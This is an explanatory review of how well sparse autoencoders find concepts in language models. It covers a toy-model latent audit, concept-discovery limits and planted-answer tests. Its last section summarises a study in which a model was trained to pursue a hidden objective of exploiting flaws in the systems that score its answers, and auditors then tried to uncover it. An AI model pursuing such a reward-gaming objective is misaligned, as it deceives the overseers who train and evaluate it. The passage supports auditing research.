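Bal trained a toy network to store 32 features, each present on 5% of inputs, in 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of them. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with 4 latents active at a time and a weak one with 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the feature's, ran 500 inputs containing only that feature, and switched the latent off to see whether the output changed. In the weak SAE, 17 of these latents never fired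 on their feature, so switching them off couldn't change the output.

The abstract describes these as features that meet the usual bar for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90, but the count of 17 includes every best match that failed, however poor the match. The text identifies only one of them as above the bar, at 0.92. At this setting, SAEs recovered an average of 11% of the 22 features, or two or three. It isn't surprising that a latent doesn't respond to a feature it barely points towards.

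The weak SAE is also an extreme case, because it uses 13 latents to describe an 8-dimensional activation in which only 1.6 features are present on average.

Bal later repeated the audit with a fully repeatable training procedure and one SAE per setting. Of the weak SAE's 22 matches, 18 met the threshold, and 3 of those never fired. On another version of the software, the counts were 19 and 4. Bal attributes the change to the new procedure producing different weights. But recovery rose from about 11% to 82%, while the original three runs had varied by only about 6 percentage points, so something else may have changed too.

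The good SAE matched all 22 features, but 2 of the matched latents never fired for their matched features, even though their cosines were above 0.999. The toy network stores some features in opposite directions, and the audit ignores the sign of the cosine, so one latent can count as a match for both features but fire only for the one it points towards. This explains all five failures in the repeated audit, two in the good SAE and three in the weak one. With the signed cosine from the first section, none of the five would have counted as a match. There may well have been other latents for these features, but the audit didn't look for them.

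Bal's recommendation is still sensible because a matching direction doesn't guarantee that a latent fires when it should, and checking takes only one pass through the encoder. The "starts with S" latent that missed "short" is better evidence for the same point. Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of their latents never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a failure rate.

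### When a miss is still a failure

If every miss could be explained by saying that the model divides the world differently, no test on a trained model could ever count against an SAE. That explanation therefore needs its own evidence. Someone who claims that a concept is not one of the model's units should be able to say what the units are and predict the effect of an edit that would show it.

The excuse that the model may not use the researcher's concept is already weak for some concepts. Editing experiments have shown that OthelloGPT's moves depend on the "mine" and "yours" directions, and that Gemma's spelling of "short" depends on the same direction as its spelling of other S words. Even if these concepts aren't units, a method meant to reveal what the model computes should make their directions easy to find.

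The excuse also doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept. A hospital may need to know whether a model's advice depends on a patient's race, even if the model's concepts differ from the hospital's. If the dictionary has no usable latent for race, the hospital can use its labels to train a supervised probe or dictionary instead.

### Finding unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that this distinction explains why some studies find SAEs useful and others don't. The disappointing results on probing and steering mostly involve concepts that researchers had named in advance. Labels give other methods an advantage for those concepts, but researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

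A latent can also be useful for discovery despite errors that would make it useless as a monitor. For example, a latent for words starting with S that misses "short" still shows that the model represents first letters. A concept missing from the dictionary is a more serious problem, because the researcher may conclude that the model lacks the concept when the SAE has only failed to isolate it.

So far, there are more examples of SAEs discovering concepts than measurements of how well they do it. Shi and colleagues discuss SAEs with up to 33.5 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Researchers found latents that they described as responding to deception, sycophancy and flaws in computer code, and changing selected latents affected the output as expected. But these examples were chosen from the successes, so they don't show how many important concepts the SAEs missed.

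People also find concepts too easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to find a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a direction in BERT, an older language model. The annotators found one for 80% of individual neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. One neuron had three convincing but incompatible descriptions, depending on which dataset the sentences came from. A newly discovered concept should therefore be tested on other data, and it then needs the same evidence that it is a unit and that the model uses it.

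### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can measure discovery by planting something for others to find. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's activations. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so the classifier could rely on gender instead. A person then read descriptions of the latents that most influenced the classifier and switched off any that seemed irrelevant to profession.

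| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents switched off | 55 of 67 | 43 of 46 |
| Worst-group accuracy before | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| After switching off the chosen latents | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| After switching off as many random latents | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| After also retraining the classifier | 89.0% | 92.9% |

Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where it does worst. After retraining, it came close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data, which scored 91.9% on Pythia and 93.1% on Gemma. The person only needed latents recognisable enough to sort, without gender labels or a single latent that represented gender. But they knew what the classifier was supposed to do, and the hidden cue was a familiar concept. The experiment also didn't include a supervised gender direction for comparison.

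*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from Anthropic and its collaborators, describes a harder test. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. They used SAEs, but also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour, so their success does not clearly show how much the SAEs contributed. The researchers knew which objective they had trained into the model, but not whether the model stored it as one direction, many directions, or only a set of separate habits.
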